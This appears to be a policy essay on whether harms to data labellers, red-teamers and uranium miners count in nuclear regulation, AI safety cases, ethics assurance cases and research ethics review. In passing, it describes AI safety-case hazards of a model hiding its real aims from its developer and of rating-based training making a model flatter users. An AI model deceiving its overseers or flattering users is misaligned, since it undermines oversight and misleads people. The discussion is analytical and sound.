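ONR tells inspectors that risks and sacrifices outside the operator's "undertaking", roughly its own business, don't count in the ALARP balance. Its example is two neighbouring sites, A and B, with different owners. If a hazard at Site A forces Site B to spend money protecting itself, Site A's operator can't count that spending when arguing that a further measure would cost too much. The two sites can make a combined argument only if they belong to the same legal entity.

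This boundary matters if a developer outsources its labelling. Suppose the developer employs 100 labellers and its ALARP argument covers their health, but it then transfers them to a contractor, where they read the same passages at the same speed. If labelling is now outside the developer's undertaking, its argument no longer covers their illness, even though their health hasn't improved.

The contractor would still owe its employees a duty, but it may not be able to do what would help most. It can provide counselling and breaks, while the developer decides how many passages to send, how disturbing they are, and whether to have a model label the worst of them. If the contractor could cut the illness by 10% and the developer could cut it by half, a rule that covers only the contractor would miss most of the possible reduction.

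British law may still hold the developer responsible, though, because the 1974 Act also protects people who aren't its employees. In 1996 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a chemical company, Associated Octel, after a contractor's employee was burned while repairing a tank at its plant. The company argued that the contractor was responsible for how the work was done, but the Lords held that the repair could still be part of the company's own undertaking. Labelling is at least as central to making a filter as repairing a tank is to making chemicals. But the injured man was working on the company's premises, whereas a contractor's labeller usually works elsewhere.

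ONR's wording could also be read to include harm to a supplier's staff. ONR says that operators should assess foreseeable risks within their "control or influence", including those from outside sources if they can act to reduce them. A developer that sets the volume and content of the work clearly has influence. However, ONR seems to mean hazards that reach a site from outside, such as an accident at a neighbouring plant, so I think the phrase is only weak support for counting harm to a supplier's staff.

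I suspect that a British developer that outsourced its labelling would have some duty under this Act to labellers at a firm in Leeds but none to labellers at a firm in Nairobi, because the Act governs work in Great Britain. The developer's regulator would then give the least protection to the workers who have the least at home.

The regulator might be able to make up for this by considering the labellers itself. ONR has some power to look beyond the operator. Its "strategic factors" include vulnerable groups, government policy and the balance of risk between sites. If stopping work at one site would leave dangerous material at another for longer, ONR can take that into account even though the first operator can't.

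But ONR normally considers these factors only when an operator has failed the ALARP test. According to ONR, if the operator passes, it goes straight to a decision, such as granting permission. The wider factors mostly help ONR decide what to do about a failure, and they can favour the operator. They would seldom give it grounds to refuse permission to an operator that had met its own duty but left people elsewhere worse off. An AI regulator with the same powers could therefore have to approve a model even if it knew that a contractor's labellers were falling ill.

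ONR also leaves out what it calls wider national factors, such as decarbonisation and "keeping the lights on", because it has neither the legal authority nor the knowledge to judge them. Ministers decide whether Britain should have a new kind of reactor.

### Deciding whether a type of reactor is worth having

A justification decision is a ruling that the benefits of a whole type of activity outweigh the harm to health it may cause. The idea comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts, and 2004 regulations put it into British law. Nobody may introduce a new type of activity involving radiation until the government has made such a ruling. Later stages of regulation keep radiation doses below legal limits and as low as is reasonably achievable.

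The minister rules on a reactor design in general, not on a particular site. He has to show only that the reactor would do more good than harm, not that it would be better than a wind farm. He can reopen the decision if important new evidence appears.

*The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (Department of Energy and Climate Change, 2010) gives the reasons for approving the EPR, a French reactor design. The main benefits were low-carbon electricity and a more secure supply. The main harm was to health, which European law defined as an estimate of the lost length and quality of life in a population exposed to radiation. This sounds very like a DALY, but the minister didn't calculate a total. He acknowledged that the benefits and harms were "not obviously comparable" but said this had not been an obstacle.

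He also declined to base the decision on an estimated number of cancers. Tiny doses to millions of people over thousands of years can add up to many deaths on paper, even if no individual's risk is detectable. The ICRP advises against using such totals in public health planning, so the minister relied on dose limits instead. Islam's method for catalytic converters is almost the opposite, because harm without a time limit could outweigh the benefit. Dose limits protect each individual better than a total does, but they don't show whether the combined harm is large.

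Two later decisions have the same title. DECC's *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2014) covers the UK ABWR, designed by Hitachi-GE. The UK government's *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*, from 2026, covers a small modular reactor (SMR) by Rolls-Royce, and Parliament still had to approve it when it came out. The three decisions treat process harm as follows:

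| Reactor | Workers at the plant | Waste | Uranium mining abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPR (2010) | Counted | Counted | Ruled out of scope, but examined anyway |
| UK ABWR (2014) | Counted | Counted | Same for miners' health; carbon emissions counted |
| Rolls-Royce SMR (2026) | Counted | Counted | Carbon emissions counted; miners' health not discussed |

For workers, the decisions rely mainly on the 20 mSv limit and on evidence that the industry stays well below it. The Rolls-Royce application used an average of 10 mSv a year as an upper value, because nobody can know the real doses until the design is complete. The 2010 decision equates 1 mSv a year with an added fatal cancer risk of 1 in 20,000 a year. If risk rises in proportion to dose, 10 mSv a year would add about 1 in 2,000. That is a substantial risk for someone who does the job for decades, although the UK government expects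 actual doses to be similar to or lower than those in the existing industry.

Waste counts because the ICRP treats managing it as part of the activity that produces it. In 2026, the government accepted that a single Rolls-Royce reactor would produce more high-level waste per unit of energy than Britain's large reactors, and called the increase an acceptable detriment. Britain doesn't yet have a permanent underground store for this waste. The government was therefore willing to consider harm that might occur many generations from now, as long as it would occur in Britain.

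### Uranium miners

A reactor can't run without fuel, so mining is as necessary to it as waste disposal. But in 2010 the minister concluded that he didn't have to consider mining abroad. DECC gives four reasons. Under the ICRP's recommendations and European law, each country should assess activities within its own borders. The British regulations gave the minister no authority to acquire information abroad. He couldn't enforce a decision there, and he had no jurisdiction to assess the social benefits of mining in another country.

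The minister thought the law did not require him to count the harms of uranium mining, but he considered them because people had complained about mining in the public consultation. According to United Nations figures, the average dose to monitored uranium miners was 4.5 mSv a year in the early 1990s and fell to 1.9 mSv by 2000–2002. The average exceeded 20 mSv in only one country and period, Gabon in the late 1980s. The minister concluded that the harm was limited, and that the EPR would be justified even if the law did require him to count it.

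The figures are reassuring about typical mines but less so about the worst ones. They cover monitored workers in countries that reported data, and mining is likely to be more dangerous in countries that don't monitor or report. Some countries reported doses of about 50 mSv. One respondent sent material on eleven countries, including accounts of former miners seeking compensation. The minister took much of this as evidence of robust regulation, because regulators had stepped in to correct problems. That reading is generous, since regulation hadn't prevented those problems.

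His legal reasons vary in strength. His lack of authority to acquire information is a weak reason, because he found useful figures without it. His lack of power to enforce is a good reason not to regulate a mine in Namibia, but he could still have given the miners' health some weight when deciding about a reactor in Somerset. His point about social benefits is better, because mining provides jobs and income, and a minister who counted only the harm would get a distorted picture. The same is true of labelling in Kenya, where some workers were upset to lose the Sama contract. But this is a reason to count both the benefits and the harms, or to admit that the balance is unknown.

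The treatment of carbon is hard to reconcile with the first two reasons. In 2014, DECC repeated the argument for leaving out miners' health but relied on life-cycle assessments that count carbon emissions from uranium mining onward. The UK government did the same in 2026, and replied to a member of the public who was worried about the energy used in mining. One could defend the difference on the grounds that carbon from a foreign mine also warms Britain, while a foreign miner's cancer harms no one in Britain. The boundary would then depend on who is harmed, not on what the minister can find out or enforce.

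Miners' health had been an issue for decades. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, concluded in 1987 that the assessment should cover the whole nuclear cycle, though the only evidence he had heard about mining came from its critics. In 1990, after an inquiry into a plant at Hinkley Point, Michael Barnes recommended that future applicants do their best to provide information on conditions for miners and people living nearby. Neither made mining a condition of planning permission. By 2010, according to DECC, there had still been little detailed study of the subject in Britain or elsewhere in Europe. In 2026, when the published summary of responses mentioned mining only in connection with energy use, miners' health was left out. The government can easily overlook a harm if it examines that harm only when people complain about it.

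A regulator who followed these precedents for AI would count harm to a red-teamer in London but not to a labeller in Nairobi. The 2010 decision suggests an easy partial remedy, which here would mean comparing benefits and harms both with and without the labellers. If a model's benefits clearly exceed its harms even with the labellers included, the regulator can approve it without deciding whether they should count. This works only if someone has collected figures on the labellers, as the United Nations had on the miners.

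### Two cases for military equipment

British defence procurement handles a different kind of process harm with a separate case. Ministry of Defence project teams prepare an environmental case alongside the safety case for a new ship, vehicle or weapon. The safety case covers the risk of death and injury, and the environmental case covers effects such as emissions, noise and hazardous waste over the equipment's life, including disposal. The team can therefore address pollution without converting it into a risk to the crew. A similar case for an AI model could cover the electricity and water used in training and filtering. It would still leave out the labellers, because their distress is neither an environmental effect nor a danger to the system's users.

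## What safety cases and ethics assurance cases for AI count

AI developers have no settled rule about whose risks belong in a safety case. Most published frameworks cover only what a model might do after release. Ethics assurance cases go further. One detailed template for them can include harm to workers and the energy used in training, but it leaves open whether labellers should be covered.

### What the top claims cover

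A safety case supports a top claim, so it doesn't need to count harms that couldn't make that claim false. Clymer and colleagues start from the claim that an AI system "won't cause a catastrophe" once the developer deploys it. They break this into narrower claims, for example that the model's weights won't leave the company's servers. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is that the system "does not pose unacceptable risk in the deployment context".

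Later work keeps the same focus. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops the part of a safety case which argues that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that could help someone do serious harm if it had no safeguards, and aims to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also uses safety cases to justify deployment, by showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

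The 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues excludes harm to labellers both by how it defines cause and by how large a harm it requires. It counts a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of the AI systems. A labeller can become ill from reading text that people wrote, before any AI system is involved, so this harm would not count even if it affected a million people.

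Red-teamers appear in these arguments as a source of evidence. In the 2025 example, the developer records how long each red-teamer spends evading the safeguards and how many harmful requests they get the model to fulfil. One supporting claim is that red-teamers are more competent on average than novice attackers and have enough resources and motivation. The outline includes no supporting claim about red-teamers' health.

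The same records would help measure exposure, because the developer would know how many hours each person had spent on the work. They wouldn't be enough, since an hour of asking about computer viruses is probably much less distressing than an hour of asking for descriptions of child abuse. The red-teaming also continues after release, so any harm from it would grow while the model stayed in use.

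### Counting process harm when setting the limit

Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave benefits out of their safety case. They say the acceptable level of risk should depend partly on the benefits of AI, but that someone else has to set that level before the developer writes the case. Whoever sets it could also take process harm into account, and the safety case wouldn't have to change.

Suppose a regulator allows deployment harm up to the size of the benefits minus the process harm, or B − P in the earlier notation. The benefits are 100. The developer's model fails the test, so it considers paying for another round of labelling, which would add 5 to the process harm:

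| | No extra labelling | Extra labelling works well | Extra labelling works badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process harm | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Limit on deployment harm | 90 | 85 | 85 |
| Expected deployment harm | 95 | 80 | 92 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

Counting process harm doesn't discourage the developer from safety work that prevents more harm than it causes. In the last column, the labelling causes 5 units of harm and prevents only 3, so the model ends up further from approval than before.

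This is hard to combine with the strict limits people propose for catastrophes. At the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the expected harm could be far smaller or far larger than the harm to labellers, depending on how many people the event would kill. Many people would also accept a strict limit for reasons other than expected deaths, but process harm isn't always negligible compared with the risks that safety cases address.

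There are practical reasons for keeping safety cases narrow. Researchers at AISI say that nobody yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier system is safe, even if the argument leaves out harms to workers and harms from emissions. A reviewer with limited time may do more good by checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon than by checking the labellers' contracts. But the narrow scope isn't settled. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists how to specify the top claim as an open problem.

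### The criticism that safety cases neglect development

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. Their main objection is that developers argue a model is safe because tests of the finished product found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test what they build, for instance against bird strikes, but the test is one step in a long argument. Engineers expect an engine to be safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design.

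For AI, this would mean recording how the developer chose its training data and methods, and whether managers considered the dangers of a new design before anyone built it. For example, a new design might improve a model's performance but make its reasoning harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues also want evidence about the organisation, since they think a safe workplace culture matters more as models become more capable.

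The comparison with engines has limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that engineers specify what an engine should do before they build it, whereas developers discover what a large model can do after they train it. Records of how a developer built a chatbot are therefore less useful for predicting its behavior, so the safety case has to rely more on tests. But tests can miss things, so the criticism still has merit.

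None of this counts harm to the people who do the work. Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider "how to mitigate eventual harms, hazards and risks". The top goal in their worked example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example covers two hazards: a model that hides its real aims from its developer, and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The controls during development are meant to prevent harm after release.

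Two examples from Feakins and colleagues show how easily workers can be left out. One is a plan for making a model less likely to help with weapons, which includes training on human ratings. They note that this training can make the model flatter its users, a side effect the developer may choose to accept, but they don't mention any effect on the people who do the rating. The other example is a nuclear plant that can't remove a harmful chemical, so it gives its workers protective equipment instead. Their AI equivalent is a set of guardrails on the model, which protect the public but not the developer's workers.

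Their approach could still help labellers. They say that safety engineers use the word "hazard" for anything that could cause physical or environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. A safety engineer could therefore consider both distress and carbon emissions. A developer could add "labeller becomes ill from reading passages" to its hazard log, a running list of dangers and who must deal with each. If it started the safety case before training, it would also write down its labelling plan while it could still change the plan, much as a nuclear operator plans for the risks of construction. But it would have no reason to include the labellers unless somebody widened the safety case's top claim.

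### An argument that nobody could reasonably reject

In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues present PRAISE, a template for an ethics assurance case. They define the use of a system as "ethically acceptable" if the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". The word "reasonably" matters because somebody will object to almost any decision. For example, a taxi company that objected to driverless taxis only because it disliked competition would not have shown that they were unacceptable.

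The claim is about use, but Porter and colleagues mean it to cover development too. They say that using a system can't be ethically acceptable if its design and development were unethical. If that is right, mistreating labellers could defeat the claim even when the finished model harms nobody. They give no argument for that principle, and a developer with a finished model might well dispute it.

PRAISE rests on four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy and distribute the results fairly. The developer lists everyone the system affects, then fills in three tables showing the benefits to each group, the risks that remain after precautions, and the limits on each group's autonomy. The developer must judge the kind, likelihood and size of every benefit and risk. The argument about fairness then draws on all three tables.

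Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a district five miles wide. They give the risks as a single list. The table below matches them to the groups they would most obviously affect:

| Group | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers | Mobility, convenience, lower fares | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy |
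| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy, biased treatment |
| Human taxi drivers | None unless someone compensates them | Loss of work |
| Workers who develop and run the system | Pay | Exploitation in the supply chain |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial, legal and reputational damage |
| City council | Efficiency, lower costs | None specified |

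They also list environmental harm from the materials in the taxis, from energy-intensive training and from the taxis' operation. Elsewhere they mention the use of cheap crowd labour to moderate content and tag images among the economic harms of AI. PRAISE therefore allows both main kinds of process harm to be counted, unlike the frontier safety cases above.

The autonomy table covers whether anyone has deceived or unduly pressured the people affected, and whether they could give informed consent or opt out. Porter and colleagues say it may include workers whose autonomy suffers while the developer is making the system. The African moderators misled by job advertisements, for example, did not give informed consent when they accepted the work.

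### How labellers would fare under PRAISE

Before weighing anything up, the developer has to satisfy three rules. No group may bear only risk. A group that bears risk and gets very little benefit must receive more benefit or some compensation. And the system must not unduly limit the autonomy of anyone who bears risk. If the developer can't satisfy these rules, Porter and colleagues assume that deployment would be unacceptable, however much everyone else would gain.

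Labellers seem to pass the first rule if their wages count as a benefit. But the template asks about benefits and risks from using the system, and a labeller's wage and illness both come from making it. She would receive the same wage if the developer never released the system. A consistent developer would count both the wage and the illness, or neither. Counting only the wage would make labellers look like beneficiaries who bore no risk.

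The second rule is harder to satisfy. In the earlier example, 1,000 labellers each received $840 in extra pay over a year, and 100 of them became ill. At $100,000 per DALY, each illness was a loss of $30,000, so a labeller starting the job faced an expected loss of $3,000 in exchange for $840. To compensate her fully in advance, the developer would have to raise the monthly bonus from $70 to $250.

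Even then, the 100 labellers who became ill would each have $3,000 towards a loss of $30,000, while the other 900 would each have $3,000 for a risk that didn't harm them. The developer has compensated labellers if they count as one group, but it hasn't compensated those who became ill if they count as a separate group. PRAISE doesn't specify how finely to divide people, and the result can depend on it. Paying for treatment and lost earnings would work better than a larger bonus, because the money would go to the people who needed it.

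If a recruiter had misled the labellers, paying them a bonus would not satisfy the third rule. The developer would need honest advertisements and a right for labellers to refuse material without losing pay. It could easily arrange both before the work began, but compensation after the work is over can't restore the labellers' choice.

After applying these three rules, the developer has to check that the system won't entrench existing inequalities. This is a serious test for work that companies send to poorer countries because labour is cheap there. Representatives of the affected groups then discuss what remains until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues worry that the richest participants will dominate, so they want the most vulnerable groups to take part and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion fair. The Data Labelers Association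 in Kenya could speak for labellers, but only if companies released its members from the secrecy agreements that stop them describing their work.

The rule against groups that bear only risk is best read as covering only risks large enough to matter to someone. Taken literally, it would forbid almost every product, including the driverless taxi, because of climate change. A farmer who never uses a chatbot still bears a little of the harm from its emissions. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 tonnes of CO2 cause about 0.9 DALYs, which is a few thousandths of a second of healthy life for each person on Earth. Nobody could reasonably reject a system over a loss that small. A labeller's one-in-ten chance of a three-year illness is easily large enough for the rule to apply.

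It is less clear than the taxi example suggests whether PRAISE covers labellers. Porter and colleagues end the paper by asking how far up the supply chain a developer should go. They mention miners, chip factory workers and the places where people label images for training, but they don't answer the question. They warn that a narrow scope keeps the work manageable but risks "wilful myopia". Labellers have a stronger claim to inclusion than miners because the developer chooses what labellers read and how quickly.

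*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) offers a version that may suit process harm better. It extends the safety case to goals such as fairness and sustainability, and covers design and development as well as deployment. A developer could then argue directly that it had made a model sustainably, without having to show that this affects the ethics of using the model. Burr and Leslie complain that audits and similar checks come "a moment too late", after a team has made the important choices. They also want affected people to take part in building the argument, so labellers could help decide which harms belong in it.

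Porter and colleagues tried PRAISE only on the imaginary taxi, and they admit that there is no agreed way to measure psychological harm or limits on autonomy. A developer could fill in the tables with vague words such as "moderate" and declare the result fair. Porter and colleagues suggest judging the template by whether it reveals problems that other methods miss and leads to real changes. For labellers, it would be a good sign if a developer cut their daily quota of passages after filling in the table of risks.

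### Ethics at the top of the safety case

A separate ethics assurance case is easy to ignore, because a board could approve a release after reading the safety case and leave the ethics document for later. The BIG argument by Habli and colleagues puts the ethical argument, based on PRAISE, at the top of the safety case, which makes it harder to ignore. The next level down is an argument about the whole system in its setting, followed by arguments about the system's AI models.

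For a chatbot with a filter, the three levels might look like this:

- Ethics: releasing the chatbot is acceptable because it distributes benefits and risks fairly.
- System: the chatbot, the filter and the company's staff together keep harm to users low enough.
- Model: the filter catches 95% of abusive text in tests, and red-teamers rarely get past it.

The lower levels support the top one but can't establish it on their own. If the filter works perfectly but the labellers who trained it received neither protection nor compensation, the claims about the model and the system still hold, though the ethical claim may fail. If it does, the safety case itself is incomplete.

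This is probably the clearest place for process harm in any of these frameworks, though Habli and colleagues give other reasons for the arrangement. They want people to see the trade-offs between safety and other values, and to connect technical tests with the setting where people will use the system. They also call for transparency about development and the supply chain, and their example is a developer explaining why it selected its training data and how it prepared the data to be accurate and balanced. That information concerns the quality of the data, so a developer could supply all of it without disclosing who labelled the data or how the work affected them.

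Like PRAISE, the BIG argument leaves its scope open, so a developer that drew its list of affected groups narrowly could complete all three levels without mentioning a labeller. Some safety engineers may also object that a single document for safety and ethics makes both harder to review, since an expert on filters isn't necessarily a good judge of fair pay. Separate reviewers for each level would resolve much of this second problem, provided the developer needed approval from all of them.

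### What standards ask for and what developers publish

Existing standards give developers little help in deciding how far up the supply chain to look. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that there is no standard way to list everything an AI system depends on, or to say who is responsible where one company's work meets another's. They warn that this creates blind spots at the boundaries between companies. Outsourced labelling falls at one of these boundaries, between the developer and the labelling contractor.

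Under the standards, developers should consider a wide range of people. According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management, lists suppliers, affected communities and society at large. A contractor such as Sama would count as a supplier, but its interests can differ from those of its workers. Another standard, IEEE 7010, uses driverless cars as an example. Ziosi and colleagues cite groups from it such as taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates, but not the people who label street scenes to train the cars.

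Many developers set their limits by capability, requiring stronger precautions for models that can do certain dangerous things. Ziosi and colleagues consider this a poor way to handle risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as those to fundamental rights. Harm to labellers is an extreme case, since no test of the finished model can detect it.

Official lists of AI risks tend to cover environmental harm more fully than harm to workers. The 2024 generative AI profile from NIST, the American standards agency, lists twelve risks, including environmental impact, but has no separate entry for harm to data workers. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to record the energy used in training and give regulators the figure on request. The code's safety chapter deals with energy and labour much less directly. It requires developers of the most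 powerful models to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Companies' disclosures are similarly uneven. Google and Mistral have published figures for their environmental impacts, and OpenAI for the computing used for safety reasoning. Anthropic's system card describes protections for crowdworkers but gives no figures on their exposure. An outsider could not complete PRAISE's table of risks for labellers from these publications.

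Some companies have begun to consider benefits as well as risks. Ziosi and colleagues note that Meta's framework assesses benefits alongside risks, and that Anthropic weighs the two when setting its deployment standards. A developer whose safety case only compares risk with a fixed limit can say that process harm is a separate matter. That answer is much weaker if the developer lets benefits justify some risk, because the developer is then judging whether the model is worth releasing, and harm to the people who made it safe is one of the harms to weigh against its benefits.

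## How research ethics review and drug approval treat harms to participants

University researchers in the United States usually need a committee's approval before they study people. The committee weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits, and it can demand changes or refuse permission. AI companies rarely need this approval for work done by labellers, and even at universities the rules don't cover many labellers. Drug companies need similar permission for their trials. But once a trial is over, the regulator treats participants' injuries as evidence of the drug's risks to future patients, and doesn't subtract the injuries themselves from the drug's benefits.

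### What an ethics committee weighs

The American rules are usually called the Common Rule, and the committees that apply them are institutional review boards (IRBs). East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* (2021) reproduces the central test, section 46.111 of title 45 of the federal regulations. Two of its requirements concern the size of the risk:

- Researchers must minimise risks to subjects. They have to use a sound design that doesn't expose people unnecessarily and, where appropriate, rely on procedures that the subjects are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment.
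- The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge that the study is likely to produce.

Suppose a university team wants people to label 100,000 disturbing passages for a filter, and the board treats the labellers as subjects. The team would have to consider whether 20,000 passages would be enough or it could reuse labels from an earlier project. The board would then compare the remaining risk with the knowledge the project would produce. A bonus like the one Sama paid wouldn't help justify that risk, because payment doesn't count as a benefit under guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has a nearly identical test for the trials it regulates.

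The board can't count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks. If the filter project also taught people how to write abuse that filters miss, the board would ignore that risk but still count the importance of the knowledge in the project's favour. The usual defence of this rule is that committees are bad at predicting such effects and might block research for political reasons.

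A deployment safety case has nearly the opposite scope, so a dangerous model could pass ethics review if its developer treated the participants well.

### When a labeller counts as a research subject

The Common Rule protects only "human subjects", meaning living people about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them or intervening in their lives, and then uses or studies it. People also count if a researcher obtains private information that identifies them. Labellers interact with researchers and supply information, so their status depends mostly on whether that information is about them. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, distinguish information about a worker from information that only comes from her.

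Kaushik and colleagues would treat a labeller who draws boxes around the cars in photographs as an extra member of the research staff, because she supplies information about the photographs. But a labeller who says which of two replies she prefers reveals something about herself. If the researchers want to learn how preferences differ between countries, she is clearly a research subject.

If they only want to train a reward model on her answers, her status is less clear. The rule covers information that researchers "use", and her preferences are information about her. But Kaushik and colleagues focus on whether a study produces knowledge by analysing the workers, and here the workers' answers mainly serve to build a model. Her status may also depend on her instructions. A labeller who follows a rulebook, for example by marking every reply that encourages self-harm, is assessing the replies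 rather than reporting her own preferences. Much safety labelling is like this, including the labelling that Markov and colleagues describe for OpenAI's filter.

Under this rule, whether someone is a human subject depends on what the researchers learn about her, which has little to do with how much the work could hurt her. Someone who chooses the funnier of two jokes may therefore be a human subject, while someone who classifies descriptions of torture may not be.

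Kaushik and colleagues defend their distinction by comparing crowdworkers with researchers who do the same work. Researchers often label small datasets themselves. In one project, the researchers highlighted the words that justified each label, and a later team hired crowdworkers to do the same job. Kaushik and colleagues argue that because the researchers weren't experimenting on themselves, the crowdworkers weren't subjects either. They add that if everyone who supplied information for a study were a subject, every laboratory assistant would be one too, which they consider absurd.

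This is a convincing account of what the rule means, but a weaker reason to be content with the result, because a laboratory assistant usually has an employment contract and colleagues to complain to, which a labeller may not have. Kaushik and colleagues accept that labellers can come to harm, and want labour and workplace safety law to protect those who aren't research subjects. But those laws generally depend on where the work takes place, while ethics review depends more on who runs the study. An American university has to protect its research subjects in Kenya as well as those at home, so reclassifying a Kenyan labeller as staff could leave her with much less protection.

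Universities disagree about what counts as research on people. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which interviews about things, such as cafeteria menus, may not count. Under Loyola University's guidance, any interaction with participants, such as a survey, would count if the researchers plan to publish the data. New York University researchers working on *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) confirmed with the review board that building language datasets with crowdworkers, including experiments on how best to collect the data, was exempt from its oversight. Kaushik and colleagues consider such experiments a clear case of research on human subjects, because the researchers compare how different groups of workers perform.

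"Exempt" has a technical meaning that may explain some of this. The Common Rule exempts certain low-risk studies of human subjects from full review, including "benign behavioral interventions" with consenting adults, but researchers have to describe the study to a review board, which decides whether it is exempt. Most crowdwork would probably qualify, but a board that read the passages sent to Sama might not consider that work benign.

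### How splitting a study avoids review

Because the test depends on what researchers do with the information, they can sometimes avoid review by dividing the work. Kaushik and colleagues describe teams that paid crowdworkers to write questions, trained models on the questions, and published the data with anonymous worker numbers. Another team later used the data to train a model that could predict which worker had written a text. A single team doing both would have needed review, but the first teams may not have needed it because they didn't analyse the workers, and the later team may not have needed it because it never interacted with them.

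One proposal would add the word "releases" to the rule, so that anyone who collects information through interaction and plans to publish it would need approval first. Because a team could still privately split a project into separate studies, the proposal would also have review boards consider related studies together.

Their example of riskier work is a form of red-teaming. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers try to draw unsafe replies from a chatbot, then used the conversations to train safer models. The workers may not have counted as human subjects, because the aim was to learn about chatbots. But the researchers also sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language, so someone could later use the data to study which workers were good at being offensive. If the data were due for release, the proposed change could lead a board to review such a project while there was still time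 to limit the workers' exposure. The change would not protect red-teamers at a company that kept its data private and was outside the Common Rule.

### Risks and people that review misses

Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, examined 6,776 papers from three leading language technology conferences between 2015 and 2020. Of the 703 that used crowdworkers, only 122 mentioned payment and only 14 (2%) mentioned approval or exemption by an ethics board. Some of the other teams may have consulted a board without saying so, but the low rate suggests that most researchers didn't think ethics review applied to them.

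Many researchers assumed that fair pay was enough. Shmueli and colleagues list several other risks:

- Psychological harm. As early as 2000, an organisation that produces language data reported that people labelling broadcast news had nightmares about the work, and it arranged activities to relieve their stress.
- Exposure of personal information. A worker who labels hate speech may reveal her politics, and the platform may record how long she takes over each item.
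- Vulnerable workers. The Common Rule requires extra safeguards for economically disadvantaged people, but a researcher who recruits online may not know who they are.
- Loss of anonymity. Searching for a worker's Amazon Mechanical Turk number could lead to product reviews she had written under the same account.
- Addiction, when researchers or platforms add game-like targets and rewards.

They rate the risk of exposing personal information as low for factual labelling and high for writing tasks. They suggest roughly the opposite for psychological harm, because labellers may have to read one hateful passage after another. A board that scrutinized projects according to how much they revealed about workers could therefore easily focus on the wrong tasks. Red-teaming is an exception, since it involves writing and may also be distressing.

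If labellers count as subjects, disturbing content can affect how a study is reviewed. Boards can use a faster procedure for studies with "minimal risk", meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine tests. Shmueli and colleagues think that exposure to sensitive material may exceed this level. That seems right for a labeller who reads about child abuse all day, though not for one who occasionally sees a rude tweet.

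Shmueli and colleagues call it a grey area whether crowdworkers count as human subjects. They warn that requiring ethics approval for all crowdwork could put universities at a disadvantage to companies, and would prefer researchers to consider the risks whether or not the law requires review. Kaushik and colleagues incorrectly describe them as wanting to treat every crowdworker as a human subject.

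Even if the rules clearly defined whether labellers are research subjects, they would still leave many people out. An ethics board's test concerns risks to subjects, so the board needn't weigh harm to a bystander or the distress of a researcher who transcribes interviews with torture survivors. It also needn't count emissions from the electricity used to train a model, because they don't harm the subjects in particular.

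Research ethics review doesn't cover most company staff and contractors. The Common Rule binds institutions that accept federal research money or agree to follow it. Nearly all American universities apply it to all their studies of human subjects, whoever funds them, but companies generally don't have to. OpenAI could therefore commission the Sama labelling without asking an ethics board, whether or not a university would have counted the labellers as human subjects.

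### Attempts to widen the review

Funding bodies can influence a project before it starts. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges applications partly on their "broader impacts". But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that applicants have little incentive to mention harms, because funders' criteria mostly concern benefits to society.

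Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review gives applicants a stronger incentive because they can't receive certain AI grants until they have discussed the risks to society with a panel from several disciplines (*ESR*, 2021). The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to include the people affected, harmful uses of the results, and unrepresentative data. In a survey, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

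These results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers reported on themselves, there was no comparison group, and a changed design isn't necessarily safer. The review covers the long-range effects that an IRB must ignore, but labellers who count as research staff could still receive little attention from either body.

AI conferences have gone further on labour and computing. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) soon had a similar one. Both organisations ask authors what instructions human annotators received, how much they were paid, whether they faced any risks, whether an ethics board approved the work, and how much computing the experiments used. NeurIPS later added a question about whether the whole project took more computing than the published experiments, as it did for Olmo 3.

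Most of these rules require authors only to report, and authors can generally answer "no" to a question if they explain why. NeurIPS's code of ethics does require paying workers at least the legal minimum wage where the work takes place, but most of the Kenyan labellers in WageIndicator's survey earned more than that and still couldn't cover their costs.

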